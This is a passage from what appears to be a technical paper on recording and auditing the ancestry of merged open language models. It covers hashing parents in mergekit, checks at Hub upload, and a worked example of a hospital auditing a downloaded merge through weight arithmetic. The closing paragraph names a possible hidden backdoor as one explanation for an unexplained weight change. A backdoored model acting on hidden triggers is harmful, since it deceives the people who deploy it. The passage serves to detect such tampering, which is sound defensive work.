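Records are harder to make for older models, because nobody can witness a training run that has already finished. An archive can hash the surviving files and sign a dated list of the hashes, which proves that the files existed by that date but not how they were made. An old merge can still be checked if its parents and recipe survive, because anyone can rerun it. Marcoroni's descendants show how quickly this can become impossible once someone deletes a parent.

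Hobbyists also have little reason to do extra paperwork, and the Open LLM Leaderboard gave some of them a reason to disclose less. Even among people who work with software, only about half knew about software bills of materials in a 2024 survey by Stalnaker and others, which Vandendriessche and colleagues cite.

The best solution is for merging tools to record a model's parents automatically. mergekit already reads every parent file and saves a copy of the recipe, so it could also save the files' hashes and the mergekit version number. The hash of a parent stored in a private folder would show that the parent exists without revealing its contents. Users could still edit the record before uploading it, so this would mostly prevent careless omissions.

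Merges made through a web interface could have stronger records. The user supplies only a recipe and the service does the calculation, much as in AIBoMGen. The service's operator could sign a statement listing the input and output files.

The Hub could also check models at upload. A simple check would confirm that the recipe and the card list the same number of parents and that each declared revision exists. A more demanding check would rerun a merge of public models and label the result as reproduced. Neither check would work well for fine-tunes or private parents. The Hub would also have to avoid penalising publishers who admit that an ancestor is unknown, since they would otherwise learn to leave the field blank.

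### Auditing a downloaded merge

Suppose a hospital downloads M, a model with seven billion weights. According to its model card, M is a linear merge of 60% A, a medical fine-tune, and 40% C, a chat model. Both A and C are based on model B. The publisher has included a full record of how M was built.

The auditor first hashes the download and compares it with the output hash in the record. If the hashes differ, someone may have changed the model after the merge, or the publisher may have attached the wrong record. The auditor notes the mismatch and continues, because the weights can help show which happened.

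Next, the auditor downloads A and C at the recorded revisions and hashes them too. The three models take up about 15 GB each. If A's hash doesn't match, the auditor looks through its version history for a file that does. If A no longer exists anywhere, the auditor can't rerun the merge, so the declared parentage remains unconfirmed, though this isn't evidence against the publisher.

Once the auditor has both parents, they rerun the recipe with the same software version and number format to get a rebuilt model, M′. Comparing weights is better than comparing files, because splitting the same weights into different files changes the hashes. An invented example with four weights shows the main outcomes. In thousandths, fine-tuning changed B's weights by (100, 0, 0, 0) to produce A, by (0, 80, 0, 0) to produce C and by (0, 0, 50, 0) to produce a third fine-tune, D. The declared recipe should change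 B's weights by (60, 32, 0, 0).

| Changes found in M | What reproduces them | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 32, 0, 0) | The declared recipe | Disclosed derivative |
| (40, 48, 0, 0) | 40% A and 60% C | Labelling error |
| (48, 25.6, 10, 0) | 48% A, 32% C and 20% D | Undisclosed parent |
| (60, 32, 0, 20) | No known combination | Unexplained alteration |

An exact match across billions of weights is strong evidence that the recipe is right. It doesn't rule out an intermediate merge that gives the same weights, and it doesn't show that A and C are safe or that their model cards are accurate. Tiny differences throughout the model usually point to rounding or a different software version, so they also support the view that the model is a disclosed derivative, though its record has a small gap.

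In the second case, the publisher named the right parents but swapped their shares. The same conclusion would follow if an earlier revision of A reproduced M exactly. The arithmetic can't show whether the swap was deliberate, but the record still names both parents.

In the third case, adding D reproduces M and reduces the shares of A and C by a fifth each. The hard part is finding D. If D improves the match without making it exact, the auditor needs to test unused siblings of D before naming D as a source, because Bin Adil and Aamir found that an irrelevant model can also improve a fit. Even an exact match doesn't prove that the publisher deliberately hid D, because they may have loaded it from a local folder and not noticed that the base-model field omitted it.

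The conclusion is less certain if the recipe used DARE and the record omits the seed. The auditor can't reproduce M exactly, but can still check each weight against the values the method allows. In a plain DARE merge with two parents, where s₁ and s₂ are the changes after all scaling, M can differ from the base by only

0, s₁, s₂ or s₁ + s₂.

If many weights have other values, beyond what rounding could explain, something besides the declared merge changed them.

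In the last row of the table, M contains everything the recipe predicts and one extra change. This could be harmless unrecorded fine-tuning, a private parent that the auditor can't obtain, or a backdoor. The auditor can ask the publisher for the missing step and compare M and M′ on the same medical questions and harmful requests. If the publisher doesn't answer, the hospital can test M′ and use it instead, since it comes from the declared parents without the extra change.
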